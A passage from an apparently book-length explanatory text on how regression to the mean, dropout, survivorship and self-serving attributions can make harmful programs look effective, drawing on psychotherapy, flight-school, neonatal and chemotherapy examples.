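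### Recovery, growing up and the placebo response

Clients also get better for other reasons unrelated to a program's methods. Regression to the mean doesn't require the population to change. In the example, average distress stays at 50, and as many people enter a bad spell as leave one. Regression also works backwards. People who score above 65 on the second questionnaire would have averaged about 61.6 on the first, although later events can't have affected the earlier score.

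Natural recovery is a real change in the problem, as when a cold clears up or a widower gets over the worst of his grief. It would happen even if a service took in everyone with the problem, including mild cases. Growing up is a slower change that also affects people who never had a problem. It can make a program's results look worse, as it may have done in Cambridge-Somerville, where the boys were nearing adolescence.

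Regression to the mean and natural recovery are hard to separate in practice, since a client's improvement after a bad month could be described as either. The distinction doesn't matter for judging harm, because either way the client would have improved without the program.

Unlike regression to the mean and natural recovery, a placebo response happens only if somebody treats the client, so it counts as a benefit of the program. Researchers often confuse it with the improvement in patients who take a dummy pill, some of whom would have improved without it. Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, searched the website of the medical journal BMJ for the phrase "placebo effect" and found this mistake in 90% of the articles.

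### How much untreated patients improve

Krogsbøll and colleagues examined how much of the improvement that doctors see would happen without treatment. They collected trials that randomly assigned patients to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment. Their main analysis covers 37 trials with 2,900 patients and eight conditions. Most of the active treatments were psychological, such as cognitive behaviour therapy, or physical, such as acupuncture, and only five trials tested drugs.

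Between the start and the end of the trials, patients on active treatment improved by 1.01 SDs, patients on placebo by 0.44 and untreated patients by 0.24. Untreated patients therefore improved 24% as much as patients on active treatment. The placebo accounted for another 20% of the improvement under active treatment, and the treatment itself for a little over half. These shares varied a lot between conditions.

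| Condition | Untreated patients | Improvement without treatment (SDs) | Improvement with active treatment (SDs) | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 60 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 45% |
| Smoking | 391 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 40% |
| Depression | 42 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 35% |
| Phobia | 28 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 34% |
| Acute pain | 63 | 0.53 | 2.12 | 25% |
| Chronic pain | 265 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 12% |
| Obesity | 46 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 4% |
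| Insomnia | 83 | −0.03 | 1.06 | none |

These figures put a rough limit on how much harm can pass for improvement. If untreated depressed patients improve by 0.44 SDs, a therapy could leave its patients up to 0.44 SDs worse off than they would have been without it, and on average they would still not get worse. Natural recovery would not hide harm from an insomnia treatment in this way, because untreated insomniacs stayed about where they were. Clients in the worked example improved by 0.78 SDs untreated, which is more than in most of these conditions. In the average condition here, a harm of 4 points would probably be visible as deterioration. But Krogsbøll and colleagues expect more improvement without treatment in trials whose patients have severe symptoms, and many services deal mainly with such people.

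The figures for single conditions are imprecise. The one for depression comes from three trials, and its 95% interval runs from an improvement of 1.27 SDs to a worsening of 0.39. Fourteen of the 57 eligible trials did not report the data needed for the analysis. Krogsbøll and colleagues also set aside six trials that gave unstable or odd results, though including them made little difference overall. They had to treat each patient's first and last scores as if they came from different people, which loses some precision. They also counted regression as part of the improvement without treatment, so readers cannot tell from their results how much of the 24% was regression and how much was recovery.

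The 24% figure may be too low for two reasons. Untreated patients know they are getting no treatment, and may report their symptoms as worse than they are because they feel deprived. The active treatments also did surprisingly well given that many were unconventional, and Krogsbøll and colleagues suspect that part of their apparent effect is bias. If so, the true improvement under treatment was smaller, and the improvement in untreated patients was a larger share of it.

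### Praise, blame and the flight instructors

People can also learn false rules from regression. Kahneman and Tversky describe a flight school where the instructors, on the advice of psychologists, had begun to praise every well-flown manoeuvre. The instructors later objected that a cadet who got high praise for a difficult manoeuvre usually flew the next one worse. Kahneman and Tversky explain that a cadet's flying varies from one attempt to the next, while his skill improves only slowly. A cadet who has flown exceptionally well will therefore probably do less well next time, whatever the instructor says. When they put the problem to their graduate students, none suggested regression. The students thought that praise might not work on pilots, or might make them overconfident.

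*Regression to the Mean*, an online teaching page, quotes Kahneman's account of a talk he gave to flight instructors. He had told them that praise works better than punishment, and one of the most experienced objected that cadets he praised generally did worse the next time, while cadets he screamed at generally did better. Kahneman then had the audience throw two coins each at a target behind their backs. Those who came closest with the first coin mostly did worse with the second, and those who missed by most mostly did better, although nobody had praised or scolded them. Kahneman concluded that because we praise people when they do well and punish them when they do badly, we are "statistically punished for rewarding others and rewarded for punishing them".

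The coins show that regression alone can produce what the instructor saw. We can't tell from them whether screaming affected his cadets, because nobody compared the cadets he screamed at with others who had flown just as badly. Screaming may have helped a little. It may also have made them worse, and he would still have seen most of them improve afterwards.

Kahneman predicted that regression to the mean would teach people to punish. Schaffner tested this in a 1985 experiment in which reward and punishment had no effect, but the participants came to trust punishment. In *Punishment Without Cause*, Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001) ran a field experiment in which leaders rewarded or punished subordinates whose performance was entirely random. Leaders who thought their subordinates were able punished more over time, while their rewards stayed about the same. Leaders who thought their subordinates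 had little ability rewarded less and did not change how much they punished, but that pattern was not statistically significant. The shift towards punishment was in the direction Kahneman predicted, but it depended on what the leaders already believed, and Notz and colleagues describe the hypothesis as only partly supported.

### The hormone that seemed to save babies' sight

In the 1940s, a new disease began to blind premature babies. Doctors then called it retrolental fibroplasia and now call it retinopathy of prematurity. Blood vessels in the retina twist and overgrow, and in the worst cases scar tissue detaches the retina. William Silverman was a paediatrician at Babies Hospital in New York, and his book *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, available on Neonatology on the Web, gives the fullest account of what he and his colleagues did about the disease.

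In February 1950, an eye doctor at the hospital saw the early signs in an eight-week-old girl, the only surviving child of a mother who had had six miscarriages. The doctors tried ACTH, a hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands and that no one had ever given to newborn babies. Her eyes improved, got worse when the doctors lowered the dose, and improved again when they raised it. They then stopped the drug, and she went home with almost normal eyes.

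The doctors had lowered the dose when the patient's eyes were better and raised it when they were worse. If the signs were coming and going by themselves, the record would have looked much the same with a useless drug. A doctor could easily take that record as proof that the drug worked, since her eyes seemed to follow the dose. The flight instructor could make the same mistake because he screamed at cadets after their worst flying, when they were likely to improve anyway.

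Silverman partly foresaw this problem. In *The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia*, his 1977 article in Scientific American, he quotes the note he wrote on the girl's chart before treatment began. In it, he wrote that at least one baby with such signs had returned to normal untreated, and that this would make any apparent benefit uncertain. But he called such a recovery "a very remote possibility".

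The hospital then gave ACTH to 31 babies with early signs. Twenty-five left with normal eyes, two were totally blind, two had lost the sight of one eye, and two had useful vision with minor scars. At Lincoln Hospital, also in New York, six of seven babies with early signs who had not had ACTH went blind. The difference was unlikely to be luck, because if babies at both hospitals had had the same chance of keeping normal eyes, Lincoln would have done so badly only about once in 500 times. But the disease was much more common in some hospitals than in others, so the two groups might have fared differently even without the drug.

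The doctors noticed that two babies had recovered without ACTH, one at Lincoln. In *Personal reflections on lessons learned from randomized trials involving newborn infants* (2003), Silverman recalls that he and a colleague had lectured the hospital for more than two years about rules of evidence that their own exciting results did not satisfy. They felt sure the drug worked, but they asked their chairman to let them run a randomised trial. Staff at the two hospitals drew blue and white marbles to decide which babies got ACTH.

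| Babies with early signs | Number | Blind in one or both eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Babies Hospital, all given ACTH | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Lincoln Hospital, none given ACTH | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Trial at both hospitals, given ACTH | 15 | about a third |
| Trial at both hospitals, not given ACTH | 18 | about a fifth |

More of the treated babies also died. Silverman gave the same figures for blindness in 1977, in the book and in 2003.

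The trial was too small to show that ACTH blinded anyone. About five of the 15 treated babies went blind, compared with about four of the 18 untreated babies. If the drug had no effect on sight, more than one such trial in three would still show the treated babies doing worse by at least that much. Silverman also once saw the head nurse draw a marble to assign a baby's treatment, put it back because she disliked the result, and draw again. In two years of cases from both hospitals, the doctors found no great difference in scarring, but the untreated babies had clearly died less often. The evidence of harm is therefore mainly in the deaths. Silverman mentions more fatal infections in the treated group, which is plausible because ACTH releases adrenal hormones that weaken the body's defences.

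However, the trial was easily large enough to rule out the cure the doctors thought they had found. If six in seven untreated babies went blind, about 15 of the 18 untreated babies in the trial should have gone blind, but only about four did.

Two years later William Owens, an eye doctor in Baltimore, reported that about three-quarters of babies with the early signs recovered without treatment. At that rate, about 23 of the first 31 babies would have kept normal eyes without the drug, and there was about a three in ten chance that 25 or more would have. Owens and his wife Ella, also an eye doctor, had already been similarly disappointed by vitamin E. When they gave it to babies with early signs, the disease seemed to stop in some of them. They then began a trial of vitamin E from birth, in which none of 11 treated babies got the disease and 5 of 15 untreated babies did. Two senior colleagues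 persuaded them to stop the trial and treat everyone. Nine other groups tried vitamin E and did not get the same result.

### When regression is small, and when it makes a good program look bad

Regression affects a group's average only if the group was selected for being extreme. If a school enrols every pupil in a program, the average will not regress, but the pupils who did worst in September will on average do somewhat better by Christmas, and those who did best will slip. A teacher who judges the program by the few pupils who worried her most will still see them improve for reasons unrelated to the program.

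A service that measures people several times before treating them will see less regression, because the bad spell has had time to pass. Three of the four blood-pressure trials that Krogsbøll and colleagues excluded had observed their patients for four to eight weeks before treatment, and the patients' blood pressure barely changed afterward.

Regression also tends to happen early. If the temporary part of each score is independent of the temporary part of the previous one, the untreated clients in the example fall to an average of 61.6 by the second questionnaire and stay there at the third. So a program that does nothing would be expected to show an early improvement that levels off. A harm that kept growing would eventually show as worsening scores, if the practitioner was still measuring.

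When people enter a program at their best, regression to the mean makes them tend to do worse afterward. *Regression to the Mean* gives the example of the Sports Illustrated jinx, the belief that athletes do worse after they appear on the magazine's cover. A basketball player who averages 16 points a game has a lucky run of ten games at 22, appears on the cover, and then goes back to 16, which can happen even if the cover had no effect on him.

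Regression to the mean also misleads practitioners when a program selects people who are doing well. For example, if an employer offers a wellbeing course only to staff who score below 35 on the distress questionnaire, they would average about 30.6 at the start and 38.4 at a retest without the course. If the course removes 4 points of distress, they will average 34.4 at the retest. The trainer will see their distress rise by almost 4 points, even though the course helped them.

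## Dropout, selective follow-up and survivorship

A practitioner usually has a first score for every client but rarely a final score for all of them. Some clients stop coming, and others finish but never answer a follow-up letter. She may then judge the program only by the clients she still has contact with. People often treat these three problems as one, although each can occur without the others.

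*Dropout* happens when a client leaves before the program ends. It can hide harm only if clients who are doing badly leave more often than those who are doing well. *Selective follow-up* happens when a practitioner learns how some former clients are doing but not others. It can occur even if nobody drops out, and it hides harm if the clients who don't reply are doing worse than those who do. *Survivorship* is the error of calculating a success rate only from clients who finished the program. It doesn't distort the rate if those who left fared as well as those who stayed, and a practitioner can avoid it by counting everyone who enrolled.

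In the example of the 100 clients, 60 improve with the program and 70 would have improved without it. Suppose that 30 of the 40 who do not improve leave early. Of the 70 who finish, 60 have improved, so the practitioner sees a success rate of 86%. Knowing that 70% improve without the program would mislead her further, because she would conclude that it helps 16 more clients in every hundred improve, when it actually results in ten fewer.

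The result depends on which 30 clients leave.

| Clients who leave early | Finishers who improved | Success rate she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 30 who did not improve | 60 of 70 | 86% |
| 18 who improved and 12 who did not | 42 of 70 | 60% |
| 30 who improved | 30 of 70 | 43% |

In general, if s is the share of all clients who improve, L the share who leave and q the share of leavers who improve, then:

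success rate among finishers = (s − L × q) / (1 − L)

This is higher than s whenever q is lower than s, that is, when leavers do worse than clients as a whole. Fairly few people need to leave to reverse the conclusion in the example. If 15 clients left and none of them had improved, the rate among finishers would be 71%. If only the ten clients whom the program had kept from improving left, the rate would be 67%, and most of the harm would be missing from the figures because the people who suffered it had left.

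Seeing more cases would not correct this error either. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls a situation "wicked" when the cases people learn from differ systematically from the cases they want to judge, and counts survivorship among the causes.

### How many clients leave, and whether therapists expect it

Psychotherapy has the best figures on dropout. *Premature Discontinuation in Adult Psychotherapy* (Swift and Greenberg, 2012) combined 669 studies of 83,834 adults and found an average dropout rate of 19.7%, with rates in single studies ranging from 0 to 74%. The average was 17% in studies that screened their participants or followed a strict protocol, and 26% in studies of ordinary practice, so a working therapist probably loses more clients than the published trials of her method suggest.

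The rate also depends on who decides what counts as dropping out. It was about 18% where researchers checked whether clients had completed a protocol or attended enough sessions, but 38% where therapists judged which clients had left too soon. A 1993 review had put the average at 47%. Swift and Greenberg suspect that older studies tended to report dropout only when it was a noticeable problem. Their own search gives this some support, because studies they found by searching for words such as "dropout" averaged 28%, while those they found through reviews of treatment effects averaged 16%.

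Newer studies have not found lower dropout rates. HealthDay's *One in Four Military Personnel Drop Out of PTSD Treatments* (2025) reports a meta-analysis by Elizabeth Penix-Smith and Swift, in which 25.6% of people in military populations dropped out of treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). HealthDay's *Therapists' Well-Being Tied to Client Dropout Rates* reports that 27.8% of 12,988 clients on an American digital therapy network left early. Experience does not reliably reduce dropout. Therapists on that network with more years in practice lost slightly more clients, although trainees lost more than qualified therapists in Swift and Greenberg's studies.

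Therapists could at least allow for dropout if they knew which patients would leave. In *Clinical judgement, case complexity and symptom scores as predictors of outcome*, Smith, Francq and colleagues (2020) tested whether clinicians could predict this for 258 depressed patients at a Scottish mental health service. At the first appointment, clinicians recorded whether they thought each patient was more than 50% likely to attend the next one. They answered no for 25 patients, 20 of whom did not return. But 99 patients in total did not return, so the clinicians had expected to see 79 of them again. Smith and colleagues write in their discussion that clinicians missed a third of the dropouts, but 79 of 99 is about four-fifths.

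The question was crude, because a clinician who correctly gave every patient a 40% chance of leaving would have answered "likely to attend" each time. Still, the answers show that few of the losses were obvious in advance. The clinicians were no better at predicting improvement. Among the patients who came back, 62% of those they expected to improve within five sessions did so, compared with 60% of the others.

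Of the 258 patients, 159 returned, and 98 of those (62%) had improved by at least five points on a depression questionnaire. Nobody measured the other 99 again. The improvement rate for all 258 was 38% if none of those 99 improved that much, and 76% if all of them did.

Therapists may also underestimate how many clients they lose. Kullgard, Holmqvist and Andersson (2022), in *Premature Dropout From Psychotherapy*, asked 116 Swedish therapists what share of their clients had stopped coming without notice over the past two years. The average answer was 8.9%, and half of the therapists put it at 5% or less. That definition leaves out clients who announced that they were quitting, so the true figure should be lower than Swift and Greenberg's, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The therapists also said they had suspected a typical dropout beforehand in 76% of cases. The Scottish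 clinicians had to guess at the first appointment, whereas these therapists may have noticed warning signs later, and hindsight probably raised their figure too.

### What happened to the people who left

In most studies that traced people who left, they had done worse than those who stayed. According to *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, 12% of patients who dropped out of therapy recovered, compared with 60% of those who completed it. If 20 of the 100 clients in the example left and 12% of those 20 improved, 72% of the remaining 80 would have improved. So an ordinary amount of dropout could make this harmful program look slightly better than no program.

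*A 10-year follow-up study of completers versus dropouts* describes an even wider gap among people who had joined group therapy for eating disorders. Ten years later, 30 of the 36 completers the researchers traced were doing well, compared with none of the ten dropouts they traced. They could not find another 12 completers and seven dropouts, so they had no outcomes for about two-fifths of the people who had dropped out.

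Neither comparison shows why the people who dropped out did worse. They may have missed the benefit of the remaining sessions, left because the therapy was failing them, or had harder lives from the start. Any of these would inflate the success rate among finishers, so a practitioner doesn't need to know the reason to get an accurate rate, but she does need to know it to find out whether the program harmed the people who left.

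Clinicians in Scotland described 139 of their own cases for *Treatment as usual psychological therapy for complex post‐traumatic stress disorder*. They reported improvement in 75% of all cases, including 86% of clients who completed therapy but only 2 of the 10 who dropped out. Dropouts made up 7% of the cases, far below the usual rate, perhaps because the clients a clinician remembers well enough to describe are mostly the ones who stayed.

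Other people drop out because they have got better. In *Is Dropout After a First Psychotherapy Visit Always a Bad Outcome?*, researchers surveyed members of an American health plan after a first visit to a therapist. Of the 2,666 who replied, 906 had not gone back within 45 days. They reported both the best and the worst outcomes more often than the others did.

*'I Just Stopped Going'* (O'Keeffe, Martin and colleagues, 2019) found the same mixture in interviews with 32 depressed British teenagers who had quit therapy without their therapist's agreement. Eighteen were dissatisfied, ten felt they had got what they needed, and four had lives too unstable for regular appointments. The first two groups and the 67 teenagers in the same trial who finished therapy were about equally depressed at the start. A higher score on the questionnaire below means worse depression.

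| | At the start | After 36 weeks | After 86 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished therapy | 45.7 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
| Left dissatisfied | 47.7 | 33.6 | 20.4 |
| Left having got what they needed | 47.1 | 17.2 | 12.8 |

The groups were small, and the only statistically significant difference was between the two kinds of dropout at 36 weeks. By 86 weeks the dissatisfied dropouts had caught up with the teenagers who finished, so studies that measure outcomes early may exaggerate how badly dropouts do.

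The therapists tended not to know that their clients were dissatisfied. Fiona, aged 13, told the interviewers that her sessions had been like "talking to a brick wall", but she had not felt able to tell her therapist. The therapist thought Fiona had withdrawn because she was afraid of feeling worse again. A practitioner can therefore lose a client without hearing the client's complaint.

Clients also disappear from a caseload when they get too ill for the service. In *Pragmatic Quasi-Experimental Controlled Trial Evaluating the Outcomes of Blended CBT*, 58 of 129 depressed adolescents dropped out. Fourteen left because their depression had eased, and another 24 moved to more intensive treatment, some after a suicide attempt. A therapist who judged her work by the remaining 71 would have missed some of the patients who did best and probably more of those who did worst.

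Dropping out sometimes has little to do with how people fare. *Patient outcomes and session dose in a randomized controlled trial* reports that participants who dropped out of a sleep treatment were about as likely to have improved as those who stayed. But the comparison covers only dropouts who completed an assessment, and the rest may have done worse.

### Who answers afterwards

*A service evaluation of PTSD Resolution therapy for military veterans* (Hall and Greenberg, 2025) examined a British charity that treats veterans and their families. Average anxiety fell from 13.9 to 7.5 during therapy, on a scale where 8 or more indicates a probable disorder. Therapists then sought follow-up scores from former clients, mostly after three months, and got them from 28%. Those clients averaged 7.1, and Hall and Greenberg concluded that scores had risen slightly but stayed below the cut-off.

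The clients who replied had been doing better than the rest when therapy ended. Of the clients who still had probable anxiety at the end, 18% gave a later score, compared with 39% of those without it. Hall and Greenberg describe the opposite pattern in their text, but the average scores are consistent with these percentages. The clients who replied averaged 5.7 at the end of therapy, which implies an average of about 8.2 for the others. The average for those who replied then rose by 1.35 points. If the others' scores rose by the same amount, the average for everyone at follow-up was about 8.9, above the cut-off. Nobody knows whether they did, and a rise that small among 48 people could be due to chance.

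Official statistics can leave out people who drop out. England's health service aims for half of its talking-therapy patients to recover, but *Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways* notes that the target counts only people who completed treatment. In 2021–22, by Hall and Greenberg's figures, 54% of the service's users completed treatment, which required only two sessions and two sets of scores, and 50% of those finishers recovered. The service therefore recorded a recovery for roughly 27% of all its users. The charity recorded a recovery for 47% of its finishers, but 82% of its clients finished, so roughly 39% of all its clients had a recorded recovery. A manager who compared only the rates among finishers might think the charity was the weaker service, when it may have kept more of its difficult clients.

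### High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer

In the late 1980s and 1990s, many cancer doctors hoped to cure more women with breast cancer by giving much larger doses of chemotherapy. Because such doses also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, doctors collected some of the patient's marrow, or blood-forming stem cells from her blood, before treatment and returned them afterwards.

The early results of high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer were exciting. *High-dose carboplatin, thiotepa and cyclophosphamide (CTC) with peripheral blood stem cell support* describes the largest early study of women whose cancer had not visibly spread to other organs but was likely to return. Its 85 patients seemed to live much longer without a relapse than similar women treated in the past, but the treatment killed 12% of them, or about ten women. *High-dose chemotherapy supported by peripheral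 blood progenitor cells*, from the Edinburgh Breast Group, covers women whose cancer had already spread. Half survived more than twice as long as the group would have expected for patients with cancer in the liver, though the group called the long-term benefit uncertain.

Women had to meet several conditions before they got a transplant. Chabannon, Cornetta and colleagues (1998), in *High-dose chemotherapy followed by reinfusion of selected CD34+ peripheral blood cells*, included only patients whose cancer had responded to ordinary chemotherapy. Of the 71 they enrolled, 15 did not release enough stem cells into the blood and nine more were not counted for other reasons, which left 47. *High-dose chemotherapy of metastatic breast cancer* cites an earlier study that also took only women whose advanced cancer was responding to standard doses.

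A cancer that shrinks under ordinary chemotherapy will probably be slower to kill, whatever the doctors do next. Suppose that, without a transplant, the 50 women out of 100 who respond to chemotherapy would live four more years on average and the other 50 would live one, for an overall average of two and a half. Doctors then give transplants only to the 50 who responded, and the transplant shortens their lives by six months, to an average of three and a half years. That is still a year longer than the average for past patients, which includes women who did not respond, so the doctors would think the transplant had added a year.

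Waiting for a transplant also filters patients. *High-dose therapy*, a report of a 1994 meeting, describes this in acute myeloid leukaemia. About 10% of patients in remission relapse within three months, and hospitals typically took about three months to arrange a transplant. Patients who relapsed early therefore never entered the transplant group, while the results for ordinary chemotherapy included the early relapses of similar patients.

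A randomised trial avoids both problems if doctors assign women by chance after they have qualified, because both groups have then passed the same tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation*, pooled the randomised trials in primary breast cancer (cancer that had not spread to distant organs) because single trials had conflicted. Their *Correction* (2012) summarises a closely related analysis of 15 randomised trials by Donald Berry and colleagues. Women who had transplants went longer without a relapse but did not live longer overall. The one exception was a 33% lower risk of death among women whose tumours lacked both hormone receptors and the protein HER2. This difference may be real, since such tumours might be more sensitive to high doses, or it may be a chance result in one subgroup.

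The trials found that transplants delayed relapse without lengthening women's lives. They did not find that transplants shortened lives on average, though the treatment was harsher and killed some women. The filters therefore made transplants appear to improve survival when they did not, and the example of the 100 women shows that they could just as easily have hidden a moderate loss.

### When filters make things look worse

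The filters can also make a program look worse than it is, as they may have done in Cambridge-Somerville. If the 30 clients who leave had all improved, the practitioner in the first table sees a success rate of 43% instead of the true 60%.

A practitioner's caseload can also mislead her about the illness. Patricia Cohen and Jacob Cohen described this in 1984 as the "clinician's illusion". On any given day, a patient who stays ill for years is far more likely to be in the waiting room than one who recovers in weeks. Suppose a clinic takes ten new patients a month, of whom nine recover after two months and one stays for five years. After five years, it will have 18 short-term patients and 60 long-term ones. About 77% of its patients will have a lasting illness, although only 10% of the people who fall ill do.

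The illusion can make a useful program look like a failure, because patients who recover stop coming. It can also hide harm. A doctor who assumes from her caseload that people with this illness rarely recover will greatly underestimate how many recover without treatment, and will see each recovery as a success for the program. Even a program that delayed recovery might escape suspicion, because it would leave her with more long-term patients and so reinforce her view that the illness is hard to treat.

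Practitioners can also drop out of a program. Jerker Denrell and James March described the "hot stove" effect in 2001. Hogarth and colleagues explain that people avoid options that turned out badly for them, so they never gather the experience that might correct a bad first impression. For example, a therapist might try a new technique with which 70% of clients improve, when 60% improve with her old one. If she gives it up when her first two clients both fail to improve, she has a 9% chance of abandoning the better technique and never finding out that it was better. A lucky start with a poor technique is easier to correct because she keeps using it and sees more results.

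The same habit can make a harmful program look better than it is across a whole profession. Suppose many practitioners adopt the program from the 100-client example, which has a 60% success rate, and each quits if her first two clients both fail to improve. About 16% will quit. Because these unluckiest practitioners have left, an average of 71% of the remaining practitioners' first two clients will have improved. Anyone who asked only the remaining practitioners about those clients would hear a success rate slightly above the untreated one.

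A practitioner therefore cannot correct for missing people by assuming that they did badly or that they did well. If 60 of her 70 finishers improved and she knows nothing about the 30 who left, the improvement rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The untreated rate of 70% falls inside that range, so even if she knows that rate exactly, she cannot tell whether she is doing harm until she finds out what happened to the 30.

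## Crediting the program for success and the client for failure

Of the 70 clients who finish the program in the running example, 60 have improved and ten have not, and the practitioner has to explain both results. Psychologists call the cause a person assigns to an outcome an *attribution*. A client's outcome can change the practitioner's opinion of the program only if she thinks the program affected it.

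*A Systematic Review of Teachers' Causal Attributions* (Wang and Hall, 2018) uses a theory by the psychologist Bernard Weiner that sorts causes by whether they lie inside or outside the person, whether they last, and whether the person could control them. If a therapist decides that a client failed because he is lazy, she is blaming something that lies inside him, will probably last, and is under his control, so she has no reason to change the therapy.

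### Self-protection and expectation

People tend to take credit for their good outcomes and find outside causes for their bad ones. Drivers, for example, blame accidents on the weather or other drivers and credit near misses to their own alertness. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, review the explanations for this and conclude that two kinds of cause usually work together. People want to think well of themselves and to have others think well of them. They also expect their efforts to work, so they accept a success without looking for other causes.

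There is decent evidence that people explain their results in ways that protect their self-image. In a 1976 experiment, people explained their test results in a more self-serving way if they believed the test was well validated than if they believed it was new and unproven. A well-validated test is better evidence of ability, so the result mattered more to their self-image. Sicoly and Ross (1977), in *Facilitation of ego-biased attributions by means of self-serving observer feedback*, told 70 women that they had succeeded or failed at a test of social sensitivity, and asked how responsible each felt for the result. An observer then gave an opinion on the same question. The women thought the observer more accurate when the opinion gave them more responsibility for a success, or less for a failure, than they had claimed. Sicoly and Ross argued that this is hard to explain without motives.

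Expectation can lead even a practitioner with no vanity to credit the program for success and the client for failure. A therapist chooses a treatment because she thinks it will work. If the client improves, she already has an explanation and looks no further. If he doesn't, she looks for a cause, but she is unlikely to start with her own skill and effort, because they were her reasons for expecting success. Some early studies found that men were more self-serving than women, but they used tasks, such as darts, that men expected to do well at. On tasks that women expected to do well at and men expected to do badly at, women showed more of the bias. People who expect to fail show less of it, and may even reverse it.

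Expectation can bias even a modest and honest practitioner who has no wish to protect herself. Its effect is probably strong, since few people spend years delivering a program they expect to fail. *Why many clinical psychologists are resistant to evidence-based practice* (Lilienfeld, Ritschel and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar problem, naïve realism, in which clinicians who trust what they seem to see conclude that the treatment caused a client's change and overlook rival explanations.

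*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson, Hyde and Hankin, 2004) combined 266 studies to measure self-serving bias. On average, people's explanations of good and bad events differed by 0.96 standard deviations in the self-serving direction, which is large for psychology. The difference varied widely between groups. It was 1.05 in American samples, 0.30 in Asian samples and 0.21 among people with depression.

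These studies mostly concern people's own successes and failures, such as exam results. A practitioner has to explain what happened to somebody else, and researchers have disagreed about whether the bias extends that far. *Reviewing the literature* (Cook and Leviton, 1980) compares two reviews of experiments in which one person tried to influence another. Miron Zuckerman's conventional review concluded that such experiments did not show a self-serving bias, while Arkin, Cooper and Kolditz combined the results statistically and concluded that they generally did. Cook and Leviton note that reviewers who count significant results tend to miss real effects, because psychology experiments are often small. They also warn that a combined estimate can look more precise than it is if the studies share the same flaw.

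### Teachers who took the credit, and teachers who took the blame

In *Some Determinants and Consequences of the Teacher's Perception of Causation*, Johnson, Feigenbaum and Weiby (1964) had students play the part of teachers. Each taught arithmetic to two pupils they could not see. The pupils did not exist, and the experimenters made up their written work. One pupil did well throughout. The other did badly at first, then either improved or kept doing badly. The "teachers" tended to credit themselves when the second pupil improved and to blame him when he did not.

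Linda Beckman (1970), in *Effects of Students' Performance on Teachers' and Observers' Attributions of Causality*, compared people who taught with people who only observed. The teachers were more likely to name themselves as a cause when a pupil's work improved than when it got worse. The observers, who had no teaching of their own to defend, did not show this pattern.

Miller and Ross (1975), in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, questioned whether results like the one from 1964 showed self-protection. A teacher whose pupil improved after a second lesson had some grounds for thinking that the lesson had worked, while continued failure after a second lesson suggested to a teacher that her teaching made no difference. Both were reasoning from the evidence they had, which is a good objection to calling them vain. Their reasoning was still faulty, because a pupil who starts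 badly may improve whatever the teacher does.

Ross, Bierbrauer and Polly (1974) then got the opposite result. In *Attribution of Educational Outcomes by Professional and Nonprofessional Instructors*, professional teachers and college students taught an 11-year-old to spell words that people often get wrong. The experimenters decided beforehand whether the child would succeed. Both groups rated the instructor as a more important cause of failure than of success, and the child as a more important cause of success than of failure. The professionals showed this pattern more strongly than the students.

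The results may conflict because Ross and colleagues used a real child, and it is harder to blame a child one has just met than an unseen pupil. The instructors may also have wanted to look modest. Shepperd and colleagues describe an experiment in which people claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought the claim would stay private. Philip Tetlock (1980), in *Explaining Teacher Explanations of Pupil Performance*, found that people think better of a teacher who accepts blame for failure and gives the pupil credit for success. The professional teachers may have been most aware of this. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they privately believed. The same doubt applies to the students of 1964, though, so we can't assume that only the unflattering answers were insincere.

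Surveys of working teachers are mixed too. Wang and Hall reviewed 79 studies of practising teachers, and most of those on pupils' failures found that teachers attributed them to the pupil or the family. In one survey of 44 American teachers, about half blamed the pupil's effort, 77% named other characteristics of the pupil, such as attention or maturity, and 30% named the family. Only 2%, or one person, named the teacher. But five of the studies in the review found that teachers took more responsibility for pupils' failures than for their successes.

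These findings can all be true. A teacher might hold herself 30% responsible when a pupil fails and 20% responsible when a pupil succeeds. She would then take more responsibility for failure than for success, as the teachers in the 1974 experiment did, but still hold the pupil mainly responsible for the failure.

A teacher who blames herself for a child's failure may not suspect the program either. She may think she explained the method badly or gave the child too little time, and resolve to deliver the same method better. A counsellor in the Cambridge-Somerville study could have regretted not visiting a boy more often, when more visits might have done more harm.

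Experience does not reliably lead teachers to examine their own methods. Wang and Hall describe a study from Cyprus in which experienced teachers were more likely than novices to attribute achievement to family background or innate intelligence, while novices thought their own influence was greater. An Italian study found that teachers with more than 30 years of experience tended to blame a failing pupil's immaturity, while those with under ten years tended to blame the parents. The studies differ on which group blames the family more, but in neither did the experienced teachers examine their own teaching more closely.

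### How therapists explain clients who do not improve

Kendall, Kipnis and Otto-Salaj (1992), in *When Clients Don't Progress*, surveyed therapists about clients who were making no progress. In explaining this, the therapists gave the most weight to the client's inability to benefit from therapy, and less to anything they had done themselves.

The therapists may have been right, since some people have problems that no available therapy would shift, and a survey can't show how often. *Therapists' Attributions for Client Premature Termination* (Murdock, Edwards and Murdock, 2010) made a more revealing comparison. It asked therapists to explain why a client had quit early, and varied whether the client was their own or another therapist's. Therapists were more likely to attribute the quitting to the client when the client was their own. Clients who quit on one therapist are presumably much like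 clients who quit on another, so at least one set of explanations must be inaccurate. The comparison doesn't show which, since therapists may be too hard on their colleagues.

### Why a one-sided record is not evidence

Suppose the practitioner knows that 70% of clients would improve without the program, and is undecided between two possibilities. Either the program helps, and 80% improve with it, or it harms, and 60% do. She can update her opinion with Bayes' rule, which tells her how far the evidence should move her:

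odds of harm afterwards = odds of harm before × P(record if it harms) / P(record if it helps)

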